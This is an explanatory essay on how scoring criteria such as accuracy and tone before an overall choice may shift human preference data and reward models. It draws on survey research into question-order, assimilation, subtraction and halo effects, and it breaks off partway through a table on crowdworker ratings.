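# How Rating Criteria First Changes Overall Preference Judgments

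## How preference data are collected and why question order could matter

Preference data are records of which AI responses people like better. AI developers collect tens of thousands of these judgments, train a model to predict them, and use its predictions to steer a chatbot toward responses that people would rate highly. Several developers also ask raters to judge separate qualities, such as accuracy or clarity, before giving their overall preference. Survey researchers have known for decades that an earlier question can change the answer to a later one. Asking these extra questions first could therefore affect the recorded preferences and, in turn, the chatbot.

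Take a rater who sees this prompt: explain to a ten-year-old why the moon has phases. Response A is two plain sentences. The sun always lights half of the moon, and as the moon circles the Earth we see more or less of the lit half. Response B is longer and warmer, and suggests trying it at home with a lamp and a ball. It also puts the new moon down to the Earth's shadow, which is wrong (the shadow causes lunar eclipses). The rater scores each response from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

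| | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Response B | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Then comes the last question: which response is better overall?

Each of the eight scores is a criterion rating. The last answer is an overall judgment, and also a pairwise choice because it picks one of two responses. The scores alone don't determine that choice, because B has the higher total, 16 to 15, but A comes out ahead if accuracy counts for much more than tone.

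The moon example is invented, but its layout follows a real one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset whose raters scored two responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The raters then chose among six grades of preference, ranging from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better", with no option for a tie. A seventh option marked both responses as invalid.

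### From choices to a reward model

Lambert reports in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training with human feedback, that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices and keeps the ratings as supplementary data.

The choices train a reward model. This is usually a language model with a new final layer, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. The number should be higher the more people would like the response. Raters never supply it. The training procedure infers it from their choices, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

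P(rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) and R(B) are the two rewards, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. If R(A) is 1.5 and R(B) is 0.5, the difference is 1 and A has a 73% chance of being preferred. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on their difference.

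Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

The formula also works backwards, from choices to rewards, so a questionnaire that changes raters' choices could change the fitted rewards. Suppose raters compare the same two responses under two questionnaires. If 73% choose A under the first, the best-fitting reward difference is about 1. If 60% choose A under the second, it is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which is less than half as large.

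Only a few raters judge each pair, and the cleaning rules can magnify small shifts in their answers. For the HelpSteer2 preferences, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar answers, rounded to the nearest whole number, and dropped every pair that came out at zero (22% of the samples). If two raters slightly prefer A and one slightly prefers B, the average rounds to zero and the pair is dropped. If the third rater shifts to slightly preferring A, the pair goes into training as a win for A.

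In the last stage, the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to score higher. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran the whole sequence on a successor dataset of 40,476 pairs. A reward model trained on the dataset's English and programming tasks raised a chatbot's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0. One trained on the multilingual tasks raised it to only 69.8.

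Length also affected the two reward models differently. When both answers were concise, each model picked the better one about 85% of the time. When the worse answer was wordier, the first model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's to 78.3%. The two groups of tasks differed in prompts, languages and annotation company, so we can't attribute this difference to how the raters worked. Still, it suggests that fairly subtle features of preference data carry over into a reward model.

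Human choices matter less where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. They matter more for tasks with no such check, and Wang and colleagues give the example of writing an engaging story. The moon explanation falls somewhere between, because its one factual error can be checked but whether a ten-year-old would enjoy it can't.

### Why developers ask about criteria at all

One reason to collect eight extra scores per pair, even if training relies mostly on the overall choice, is to diagnose a chatbot's faults. A chatbot that keeps losing comparisons could be making mistakes or being rude, and the choices alone don't show which. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, gave each output an overall score and a set of labels, including one for failing to follow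 the instruction, before ranking all the outputs.

Developers also use criteria to guide the rater. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. Raters compared its answers in seven steps, a procedure meant to reduce noise in the labels. They judged the trustworthiness of each answer's sources, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and compared the two answers on unsupported information, usefulness and coherence. They then gave a final rating of overall usefulness. A comparison took about ten minutes. For most of the project, all the steps before the final rating were optional 90% of the time, so raters may have given some final ratings after answering hardly any of the criterion questions.

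The OpenAI team trained the reward model only on the final rating. They also tried having the model predict some of the other answers, but its accuracy did not improve significantly. The criterion questions could therefore affect the finished reward model only by changing the final rating. They were meant to change that rating, so an unwanted influence would be hard to spot.

The third use is to train on the criterion ratings directly. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained one model to predict all five scores and another to predict only helpfulness. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the two models scored 92.4 and 93.0. They got their best score, 94.1, by training the helpfulness model further on the pairwise choices. The ratings had some value for training, though helpfulness is already close to an overall judgment.

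Ratings can't fully replace asking raters to choose between responses. Raters showed a consistent preference for one response in 45.5% of HelpSteer2 pairs with the same helpfulness score. A developer who wants both ratings and choices has to ask for one of them first.

### What question order is, and what it isn't

The moon task uses criteria-first order, in which the rater gives eight criterion scores and then picks the better response. In overall-first order, the rater picks the better response and then gives the eight scores. A third group, the overall-only control, picks the better response and sees no questions about criteria.

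The control is useful from the second pair onward, because by then overall-first raters know that questions about accuracy and tone are coming and may read the responses with those questions in mind. For the first pair it is redundant, since overall-first raters also choose before they score.

Studies can also fall between these types. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzes PRISM, a public dataset whose participants scored whole responses before rating the qualities of the top response. But they had already reported in an opening survey how much factuality, creativity, safety and other qualities mattered to them.

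Question order is different from response order, though the two are easily confused. Kalton and Schuman's *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* treats the order of questions and the order of answer options as separate topics. In the HelpSteer2 data, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Either stronger models had produced more of the second responses, or raters favored whichever response they had read last. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) offers some support for the second explanation. It reports recency effects for audio responses, which raters have to hear one after the other, and recommends counterbalancing, which means using each presentation order equally often. Counterbalancing the responses deals with this problem but does not change the order of the questions.

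Question order also differs from the order of items in a session. A rater who has just read five terrible explanations of the moon may rate the sixth more generously. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, give the example of a very hateful post that makes later posts seem less hateful. They add that labelers may become more careful with practice, or bored and careless. The usual remedy is to shuffle the items.

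A study can randomize the order and placement of the items being compared and still ask its questions in a fixed order. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), raters compared pairs of data reports in random sequence, with left and right assigned at random, but every rater judged seven dimensions before the overall winner. Any effect of those seven judgments on the overall judgment was therefore present in all the data.

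In some tasks, an effect of this kind is intended. The final question in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) asked raters to name a winner based on their evaluation "across all dimensions", so ignoring their earlier answers would have meant disobeying the instructions. The moon task asks only "which is better overall?", so it is unclear whether the rater should add up the scores or start afresh.

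### Why the order might change the choice

Order effects are common in opinion surveys. Tourangeau, Singer and Presser (2003), in *Context Effects in Attitude Surveys*, ran five question order experiments in each of two surveys about privacy. In both surveys, question order changed the answers in four of the five experiments. Many people have no settled view on privacy, just as a rater has no settled view of two responses that appeared a minute ago.

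Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often form their preferences on the spot, from whatever considerations are prominent at that moment. Asking about accuracy is a direct way to make it prominent. They concede that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences, so an effect of question order is more likely when the responses are close in quality.

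There is also some evidence that the layout of a labeling task can affect the trained model. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which labelers marked tweets for hate speech and for offensive language, either on one screen or on two. Labelers who used two screens marked more of both, and models trained on their labels performed better on several measures. The experiment varied the screens, not the order of specific and overall questions, so it shows only that a modest change in task design can affect the trained model.

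### Two signs of an order effect

The simplest sign of an order effect is a shift in the average answer. If 73% of raters choose A in one order and 60% in the other, and chance can't explain the gap, the order has changed the result. The choice could move closer to the earlier ratings (an assimilation effect) or further from them (a contrast effect).

An order effect can also leave the average alone and change the correlation between the specific answers and the overall one. Suppose that half of the raters notice the moon error and mark B down for accuracy, and that the other half miss it. With 100 raters in each order, the choices might come out like this:

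| | Choose A, of 50 who noticed the error | Choose A, of 50 who missed it | Choose A, of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall-first order | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Criteria-first order | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The correlation between noticing the error and choosing A rises from 0.2 to 0.8, but a researcher who compares only the totals would find no difference between the two orders. A reward model trained on this pair alone would also assign equal rewards to both responses in either order. On pairs where everyone notices the error, however, raters who chose in the same way would pick A 60% of the time in one order and 90% in the other, which corresponds to reward differences of 0.41 and 2.2.

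Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, complained that most survey experiments compared only the totals, and found several cases where this hid differences between groups of respondents. In one, interviewers asked Americans about their confidence in major companies either before or after asking whether they agreed with statements such as "the rich get richer and the poor get poorer". Among people who agreed with that statement, 22.6% had a great deal of confidence when the confidence question came first and 11.9% when it came second. Among people who disagreed, the figures were 39.2% and 38.9%. Average confidence fell, and the gap between the groups grew from about 17 points to 27.

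Smith also counted how many of six such statements each person accepted. Among people who accepted none, confidence rose from 40.0% to 51.5% when the statements came first. That group had only 108 members, so the rise may be due to chance. If it is real, it partly offset the falls in other groups, so the average change understates how many people the order affected.

Correlations between criterion scores and overall preferences need careful interpretation because question order can change either answer. A rater who chooses B overall first may then score B's accuracy more generously, a form of the halo effect, which also ties the scores to the choice. In HelpSteer2, preferences correlate at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. The raters may have already had a preference and reported it twice, or they may have chosen to match the scores they had just given. Distinguishing these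 explanations requires data from more than one question order.

Any order effect also has to stand out from ordinary inconsistency, which is large. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Unlike a consistent shift in one direction, random inconsistency mostly averages out over thousands of pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether screening out inconsistent answers would improve a reward model, and not every flaw in the choices necessarily affects the trained model. Research therefore needs to establish both whether answering the criterion questions changes the choice that follows and whether the change is large and consistent enough to alter the trained model.

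## Assimilation and contrast between specific and overall questions

Around 1980, American survey researchers got opposite results from nearly the same experiment, in which they asked married people about their marriage and about their life as a whole. Schuman and Presser reported in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) that people rated their lives as less happy if the marriage question came first, while Smith (1982) found that they rated their lives as happier.

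Most married people say their marriage is happy, so Smith's result was an assimilation effect and Schuman and Presser's was a contrast effect. The questions were too similar for their content to explain the difference. Psychologists eventually explained it with two mechanisms that have opposite effects, one involving memory and the other conversation.

### How an earlier answer enters the overall judgment

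People answering a survey question have only a few seconds, which is too little time to review their whole lives. Schwarz and Strack (1999) argue in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* that people form such judgments on the spot, much as Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters do. People use whatever information is accessible, or comes to mind easily, and stop searching once they have enough to answer.

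Some information is always accessible. Someone going through a divorce, for example, will think of it without being prompted. Other information is accessible only because something, such as an earlier question, has just brought it to mind. People who are asked about their marriage recall facts about it and form an opinion. When they are then asked about their life as a whole, they think of the marriage first and give it more weight than they otherwise would, so their second answer resembles the first.

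*Unpacking the Determinants of Life Satisfaction*, by Angelini, Bertoni and Corazzini, reviews several experiments of this kind. In one, people who had just recalled three positive events from their lives reported higher life satisfaction than people who had recalled three negative ones. In another, people reported lower life satisfaction after answering questions about politics.

If accessibility is the cause, asking about something people would have thought of anyway should make little difference. In the moon task, some raters will notice response B's factual error while reading, so they will have it in mind whichever question comes first. Others will find it only when they have to score accuracy and go back to the text. These raters learn something new, whereas survey respondents may be reminded of facts about their own marriage but rarely learn any from a questionnaire. The survey experiments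 may therefore understate how much a criterion question can affect a rater who has read quickly.

### How people come to leave it out

Suppose a friend asks how your knee is, and you say that it's terrible. If the friend then asks how you are, you probably won't mention the knee again, because your friend has just heard about it and must want to know about everything else. The philosopher Paul Grice described this kind of expectation in the 1970s: speakers try to tell their listeners something new, and listeners assume that people who ask them questions want new information.

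People apply this norm against redundancy when they answer questionnaires, where they can't ask the researcher what a question means. After a question about their marriage, they may read a question about life satisfaction as "aside from your marriage, which you have already told us about, how satisfied are you with your life?" Survey researchers call this subtraction, because people take their marriage out of the judgment.

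Consider two people who would both score the rest of their life at 6 out of 10. One scores the marriage at 9 and the other scores it at 3. Let marriage normally make up a quarter of the general judgment, half when it is fresh in mind, and none when people set it aside. Their life satisfaction scores are then:

| | Life question first | Marriage fresh in mind | Marriage set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
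| Happily married | 6.75 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Unhappily married | 5.25 | 4.5 | 6 |

If most people are happily married, average life satisfaction rises when they have just thought about their marriage and falls when they leave it out of their answer. That would explain Smith's result and Schuman and Presser's. If half of the people are unhappily married, the average is 6 in every column and only the correlation changes, as it did among the raters who noticed or missed the moon error. Most of the later experiments therefore compared correlations.

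### The experiments of 1988 and 1991

Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), in *Priming and Communication*, asked students how satisfied they were with their dating and with their life in general. When the life question came first, the two answers correlated at .16. When the dating question came first, the correlation was .55. A third group also answered the dating question first, but a lead-in told them beforehand that they would be asked about both dating and life. Their correlation was .26.

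The lead-in can't have made dating harder to recall, since these students had just answered a question about it. It must have changed how they used the information. Questions presented as a pair belong to the same exchange, in which it is odd to repeat yourself. Without the lead-in, the students could treat the life question as the start of a new exchange.

Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, repeated the test with 456 adults and added the case that matters most for a rating form, in which several specific questions come before the general one. They divided the adults among nine conditions. Some people answered the life question first, some answered it after a question about their relationship, and some after questions about work, leisure and their relationship. In some conditions a joint lead-in introduced the questions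 as a set. These were the correlations between satisfaction with the relationship and satisfaction with life:

| Specific questions before the life question | No lead-in | Joint lead-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | .32 | |
| One (relationship) | .67 | .18 |
| Three (work, leisure, relationship) | .46 | .48 |

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that goes along with variation in the other. By that measure, relationships accounted for about 10% of the variation in life satisfaction when the life question came first, 45% when it followed one relationship question, and 3% when it followed the same question with a lead-in. An analyst who used only one of these questionnaires could have concluded that relationships make up nearly half of happiness or that they hardly matter, depending on the questionnaire.

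In the remaining conditions, the researchers changed the wording of the life question. When they explicitly told people to set the relationship aside, the correlation was .20, about the same as the .18 with the lead-in. This is good support for the conversational explanation, because people who read the lead-in answered as if they had received that instruction.

These correlations are imprecise because each of the nine conditions had only about 50 people. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of .67 runs from .48 to .80, and the interval around .32 runs from .05 to .55. The rise from .32 to .67 and the fall from .67 to .18 are both statistically significant, but the difference between .32 and .18 is not. The experiment therefore shows that the lead-in removed the assimilation effect, but not that it lowered the correlation below the original .32.

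The results for three questions are even weaker, since the rise from .32 to .46 could easily be due to chance. The lead-in seems to have mattered after one question and not after three, but the comparison behind that claim (.18 against .48) gives a p-value of about .05 one-tailed and .10 two-tailed. Schwarz and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. That is defensible if they made the prediction before seeing the data, but less so for a theory that can predict movement in either direction. They also compared average life satisfaction between the conditions and found no reliable contrast effects.

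### Why several questions invite a summing-up

Schwarz and colleagues had reason to expect that people would set aside one topic more readily than three. If an interviewer asks about your relationship and then about your life, you can sensibly take the second question to mean the rest of your life. After questions about your work, leisure and relationship, little is left to report. A general question at the end of such a list sounds like a request to take everything together, and a summary can repeat earlier answers without breaking any norm. A lead-in that presents the questions as a set strengthens this reading.

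More questions also mean that each topic gets a smaller share of attention. Suppose that *m* aspects come to mind, that people average them with equal weight, and that the aspects vary independently and by the same amount. The overall judgment then correlates with each aspect at 1/√*m*:

| Aspects that come to mind | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of each with the overall judgment | .71 | .58 | .50 | .45 | .32 |

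Ten aspects would give the correlation found when the life question came first, two would give roughly the result after one specific question, and five roughly the result after three. The match is loose because the aspects of a real life overlap and real answers contain noise. But it shows how the correlation with any single topic can fall as the list grows, even if people still include every topic on it.

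This predicts that raters in the moon task, who score accuracy, clarity, completeness and tone before giving an overall judgment, will treat the final question as a request to sum up. Their overall judgment should correlate moderately with each criterion, at about .5 if the four are independent and higher if good responses tend to be good at everything. It should correlate very closely with the four combined. A study that looked only at accuracy could therefore miss most of the effect. Qualities that the form leaves out are the most likely to count for less. For example, a rater might have felt that response B was too long for a ten-year-old, but may forget this when adding up four scores, none of which covers length.

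The effect of a form with only one criterion is harder to predict. A developer worried about factual errors might add a single accuracy question before "which response is better overall?" If response B contains an error, the rater now has it fresh in mind, which should favor A. But if both questions sit under one heading, the rater, having just reported the error, may take the second question to mean "and apart from accuracy?" That would favor B, and accuracy could then count for less in the preference data than it did before the developer added the question.

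Angelini and colleagues ran the survey experiment that most closely resembles a form with many criteria. In early 2013 they recruited students, mostly of economics, from three universities in northern Italy and randomly assigned them to three questionnaires. All three began with background questions and asked students to rate their satisfaction with life on a ten-point scale. The first asked the life question immediately after the background questions. The second listed six areas of life (income, family, job, friends, romantic relationships and health) before the life question. The third asked students to score each of the six areas before the life question.

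Reading the list of six areas made no difference, but scoring them raised average life satisfaction, made the answers less spread out, and strengthened their correlation with the six scores. These results are consistent with people averaging their scores. An average of six scores is usually less extreme than a single score, so people who average should differ less from each other than people who judge by whatever comes to mind. The effect was larger among students in bad health, perhaps because considering the other five areas stopped one problem from dominating their judgment.

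Timing could also explain the rise in the correlation. The students who answered the life question without any mention of the six areas didn't score those areas until 20 days later, and two answers from one sitting usually agree better than two given almost three weeks apart, whatever the order. This doesn't affect the comparison of averages or the finding that listing the areas alone had no effect. If that finding carries over to annotation, describing the criteria in the guidelines would have little effect on the overall judgment, and only scoring them would shift it. It may not carry over, however, because rating guidelines are longer than a list of six words and raters have more reason to study them.

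Raters who sum up the parts may also weight them differently. Saeki, Oishi and colleagues, in *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures*, asked Japanese and American participants to score areas of their lives either before or after judging their life in general. The Americans gave more weight to their best areas than the Japanese did, particularly when they had scored the areas first. The Japanese tended to give more weight to their worst. In the moon task, B has two scores of 5 and A has one, but B also has the lowest score, a 2 for accuracy. Two raters with identical scores could therefore pick different winners if one gives more weight to strengths and the other to faults, and scoring the criteria first may increase that difference.

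### The inclusion/exclusion model

Schwarz and Bless (1992), in *Constructing Reality and Its Alternatives*, turned these findings into a general account of assimilation and contrast. They argue that to judge something, people need a mental picture of it and another of a standard to compare it with. Information that has just come to mind can go into either picture. The judgment moves toward that information if people include it in their picture of the thing they are judging, and away from it if they exclude it.

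Exclusion can work in two ways. In subtraction, people leave the information out and judge what remains, as with the marriage they have already reported. People can also make the excluded information part of the standard, which affects how they judge everything they compare with it. Schwarz and Bless asked Germans to think about politicians caught up in a scandal. Afterwards, participants trusted politicians in general less but trusted particular other politicians more. The disgraced politicians belong to the general group, so thinking about them lowered trust in it. When participants judged other politicians individually, they compared them with the disgraced ones, and most seemed more honest by comparison.

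The distinction also explains why question order and item order can have opposite effects. Accuracy is part of a response, so a low accuracy score should normally lower the overall judgment of that response. A terrible response earlier in the session can only serve as a standard of comparison, because it is not part of the current response, and so it can make the current one look better.

In the model, people include information in their judgment by default. They exclude it if they suspect that it came to mind for an irrelevant reason, if it doesn't seem to belong to the thing they are judging, or if using it would mean repeating themselves. These checks take some thought, so a hurried or tired rater should be more likely to include whatever comes to mind. A single fact has less influence the more other considerations a person has in mind.

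The model explains very little when researchers choose the mechanism after seeing the result, because it can then accommodate almost any result. If the general answer moves toward the specific one, they can say that people included the information, and if it moves away, that people excluded it. This criticism does not apply to the lead-in experiments, because the researchers changed the conversational setting and predicted the results beforehand.

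### Replications of the life satisfaction result

*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a project that repeated published psychology experiments at many sites, included the simplest comparison from 1991. The 7,460 participants answered questions about their relationship and their life as a whole, in random order. The correlation between their answers was .38 when the relationship question came first and .44 when it came second. With so many people the difference is statistically significant, but it is tiny and in the opposite direction to the 1991 result, where asking about the relationship first raised the correlation from .32 to .67.

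One objection is that most of these people had just done other psychology tasks, which could have brought other thoughts to mind, whereas in the original study nothing came before the two questions. Klein and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 470 people who had done this task first. The correlation was .41 in both orders. The confidence interval is consistent with a modest effect, equivalent to a rise from .41 to about .55, but not with one as large as the original.

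Perhaps most people already think of their relationship when they judge their life, so asking about it first adds nothing. The accessibility principle would then be sound, but this would be a poor example of it. Or the original difference may have been largely luck, which is possible with 50 people in a group. We can't tell from the replication which explanation is right. It also repeated only two of the nine conditions, so it did not test the joint lead-in or the effect of three specific questions. The prediction that people sum up several criteria when they are asked about them first still rests on the small groups in the 1991 study and on later studies with other designs.

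Other attempts to find the effect in life satisfaction surveys have also had mixed results. Schimmack and Oishi combined them in a 2005 meta-analysis, and Replication Index's *Thinking Too Fast About Life-Satisfaction Judgments* adds a correction for publication bias. If journals mostly publish significant results, small studies will be published mainly when their effects happen to be large, so larger studies will show smaller effects on average. The analysis fits a line to this relationship and extends it to a hypothetical study with no sampling error to estimate the true effect.

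The line had a clear slope, a sign of publication bias (z = 3.85). The corrected effect was close to zero and not significant (p = .088). Three results from Strack and Schwarz's own studies were far above the others. Schimmack, whose blog is Replication Index, is a long-standing critic of this research and not a neutral judge. The method also has limits, since small studies sometimes find larger effects because their settings were more carefully controlled. But *Many Labs 2*, which needed no correction for publication bias, also found an effect near zero. Predictions about how question order affects raters therefore shouldn't start from the assumption that the correlation will double.

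### Effects on average answers

The evidence that question order can shift the average is much better. In *Question order bias revisited*, Thau, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered split-ballot experiment, publishing their plan in advance and randomly assigning people to versions of the questionnaire. The 460 respondents represented organizations that had received grants from a Danish government agency. They answered as professionals and had dealt with the agency recently, often at length, so their opinions should be among the hardest for a questionnaire to change.

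Respondents who rated specific services first, such as the handling of applications, rated the agency higher overall than respondents who gave the overall rating first. A large embezzlement scandal at the agency broke while the survey was running, but it affected satisfaction less than question order did.

An earlier American experiment by Van de Walle and Van Ryzin (2011) found the reverse: people who first rated a series of local public services were less satisfied with their local government overall. Thau and colleagues suggest that the structure of the questions explains the disagreement. Their own questions covered aspects of one service, which people could easily combine, whereas the American survey listed separate services. Criteria for an AI response resemble the Danish case, because accuracy and tone are aspects of one piece of text. If Thau and colleagues are right, raters should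 assimilate. However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the two studies also differed in country, in respondents and in how well respondents knew what they were rating.

The Danish result only partly fits the theory. If specific answers gain weight because they are fresh in mind, the overall rating should correlate more strongly with them when the specific questions come first, but the correlations were much the same in both orders. The specific questions may have reminded everyone of services that had worked reasonably well and so raised all the overall ratings by a similar amount, which would not change the correlations.

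Asking about a single topic first can shift the average overall rating. *The utility of self-rated health in population surveys* reports an experiment in a nationally representative survey of American adults, in which people who answered questions about their bodyweight before rating their general health were more likely to report worse health. Earlier studies had found similar shifts, but with between 8 and 36 health questions before the general one. People in this experiment seem to have included bodyweight in their general rating, although under the norm against redundancy they would have left out a topic they had just discussed.

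Pew Research Center found an even clearer shift in a December 2008 poll, near the end of George W. Bush's presidency. When Pew asked only whether people were satisfied with the way things were going in the country, 78% were dissatisfied. When it first asked whether they approved of Bush's performance, 88% were dissatisfied. Pew calls this a contrast effect because it uses that term for any question order that makes the answers to two questions differ more. Under the definition used here, it looks more like assimilation, since Bush was unpopular and the general judgment moved in the same negative direction. Because studies define these terms differently, their labels can be compared only after checking which judgment moved and in what direction.

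Pew also advises survey designers that people tend to leave a specific topic out of a later general rating, with some exceptions. But the results from the health experiment, the Danish survey and the Italian students all fit better with people including the topic. Exclusion seems to occur, but designers can't safely assume it will.

### Evidence for subtraction

Some direct evidence of exclusion comes from outside the psychology laboratory. *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* describes telephone interviews with 913 adults in Oregon and 786 in Idaho about the economy of their state and of their own community. Answers about the state economy changed when they followed a similar question about the local one. The interviewers also asked an open-ended question at different points. This was useful because people's reasons in their own words, unlike ratings, can show whether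 they left something out.

The best-known example of apparent subtraction comes from questions about abortion. In 1979, 60.7% of respondents supported allowing a married woman to have an abortion because she wanted no more children. Support was 12.6 percentage points lower among people who had just answered a question about abortion when the baby is likely to have a serious defect. According to the subtraction account, people normally count a possible defect among the woman's reasons, but exclude it once they have answered a separate question about it. The alternative explanation is perceptual contrast, in which not wanting more children seems a weaker reason next to a very strong one, just as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one.

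Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated the experiment with 14 samples in 12 countries. Support fell by between 3.4 and 20.8 points in 13 of the 14 samples, with Japan the only exception. The question order effect had persisted after 35 years, in several other languages and in online surveys.

Its explanation has less support. Both accounts require people to see a birth defect as a stronger reason for abortion than not wanting more children. In Denmark, Norway and Sweden, about equally many people supported abortion in either case when that question came first. There should therefore have been no order effect, but support still fell by 3.4 to 10.7 points. Stark and colleagues conclude that something else must cause the effect there, and perhaps in the other countries too. They also describe an older study in which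 Bishop and colleagues asked people why they favored or opposed abortion for a woman who wanted no more children. Nobody mentioned a birth defect, so it is hard to see how people could have been subtracting that reason from their answers.

The same surveys gave stronger support to a different mechanism. When people were asked whether unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money on elections, their first answer influenced their second, apparently because treating both alike seemed fair. This effect should appear only where people favor one side to begin with. It appeared in six of the seven samples that met this condition (Iceland was the exception) and in none of the four that didn't. A rater who scores two responses on the same criterion might feel a similar pull toward treating them alike, which would affect the criterion ratings themselves, before any overall judgment.

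### How large the effects are

Most published experiments tested pairs of questions that researchers expected to interact, which makes order effects look more common than they are. Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* by using data from a survey in which Facebook asked 11,793 users up to 53 questions about its product and the company. The questions were in random order, so the researchers could check every question against every possible predecessor.

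About 10% of the question pairs showed any effect of one question on the next. These effects were usually below 0.2 standard deviations, and many depended on which half of the question positions the researchers analyzed. A question's position in the survey mattered somewhat more. In the worst case, answers differed by about 0.3 standard deviations between the beginning and the end. In a second survey, with over 4,000 people in each group, two fixed orders shifted average answers by no more than about 0.3 standard deviations compared with a random order.

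Zhang and colleagues consider this small, and it is small for predicting the answers to skipped questions, which is their purpose. It can matter more for a forced choice. If opinions follow a bell curve and people are evenly split, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations raises one side's share from 50% to 62%. The survey also wasn't designed to test specific questions followed by a general one, and random order scatters related questions across a long questionnaire. A rating form, by contrast, puts all the criteria directly before the overall judgment and asks about the same two responses throughout, which should make an effect easier to produce than in almost any of these surveys.

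## Halo effects in human raters and language-model judges

The survey experiments measure how specific answers affect the general one, but an overall impression can also affect the specific answers. A rater who likes response B's friendly tone and its experiment with a lamp and a ball may score its accuracy at 4, even though the response gets the cause of the new moon wrong. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their subordinates' physique, intelligence, leadership and character agreed too closely for such different qualities. On any rating form, a halo effect means that scores on separate criteria correlate more than the qualities themselves do.

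Unlike assimilation, which changes the overall judgment, a halo effect changes the criterion ratings. It can occur whatever the order of the questions, even on a form with no overall question. Both effects can occur on the same form, as when a rater's liking for B raises its accuracy score and that score is then fresh in mind when the rater picks the better response. The developer added the accuracy question to make raters consider errors, but the raised score gives this rater a reason to overlook one.

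### What a high correlation can't tell us

Suppose a developer finds that tone scores correlate at .8 with overall scores. As with the helpfulness scores and preferences in HelpSteer2, raters may have reported one impression twice or based their second answer on their first. Tone may also have been so striking that it influenced all the other scores, including those for clarity and accuracy. Or the qualities may really go together, because a chatbot good enough to get the tone right usually gets its facts right too.

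Different processes can produce the same correlation between tone scores and overall scores. If each score is a general impression plus independent noise with a quarter of the impression's variance, the correlation is 1/(1 + 0.25) = .8. It is also .8 if the overall score is 0.8 times the tone score plus 0.6 times everything else, with all three standardized and tone uncorrelated with the rest. If raters in the second case gave tone that much weight only because they had just scored it, removing the tone question would change their overall scores, whereas in the first case it would not.

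Researchers sometimes conclude from correlated ratings that people derived their overall ratings from their specific ones. *Testing the Testers* (2025) draws this conclusion from a study in which people rated simulated phone calls from platforms that test voice assistants. Four specific ratings accounted for 89% of the variation in their overall rating of how well a call followed its scenario, and other specific ratings accounted for 87% of the variation in overall naturalness. Participants may have derived their overall ratings this way, but the result would have been the same if they had liked or disliked each call and answered every question accordingly.

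Scores on different qualities can also correlate strongly because the qualities themselves tend to occur together. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) examined school essays that trained people had scored on several traits. Correlations between the trait scores ranged from .54 to .74, but Sunkavalli doesn't count this as evidence of a halo effect, because students who organize an argument well also tend to write good sentences. To detect a halo effect, researchers need either an independent measure of the qualities or an experiment that changes how people give the ratings.

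### Rating criteria separately or together

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, ran such an experiment on Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Crowdworkers wrote 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles for an imaginary job application. Other workers then scored these texts from 1 to 5 on coherence, organization, writing style, readability and "overall". In one condition, workers scored a single criterion per task, and in the other they scored all five together, in shuffled order. Each text received 100 ratings per criterion in the first condition. In the second, each review received 74 ratings per criterion and each profile received 100.

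The main measure was the variance of the scores that one worker gave one text. In the moon task, response B's scores of 2, 4, 5 and 5 have a variance of 2. If the rater's liking for B raised its accuracy score to 4, the variance would fall to 0.33. A halo effect should therefore reduce the variance across criteria, as it did in both sets of texts:

| | Rated separately | Rated together |
|---|---|---|
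| Reviews, variance across criteria | 0.538 | 0.338 |
| Profiles, variance across criteria | 0.558 | 0.404 |
| Reviews, variance across texts | 0.947 | 0.744 |
| Profiles, variance across texts | 1.019 | 0.907 |

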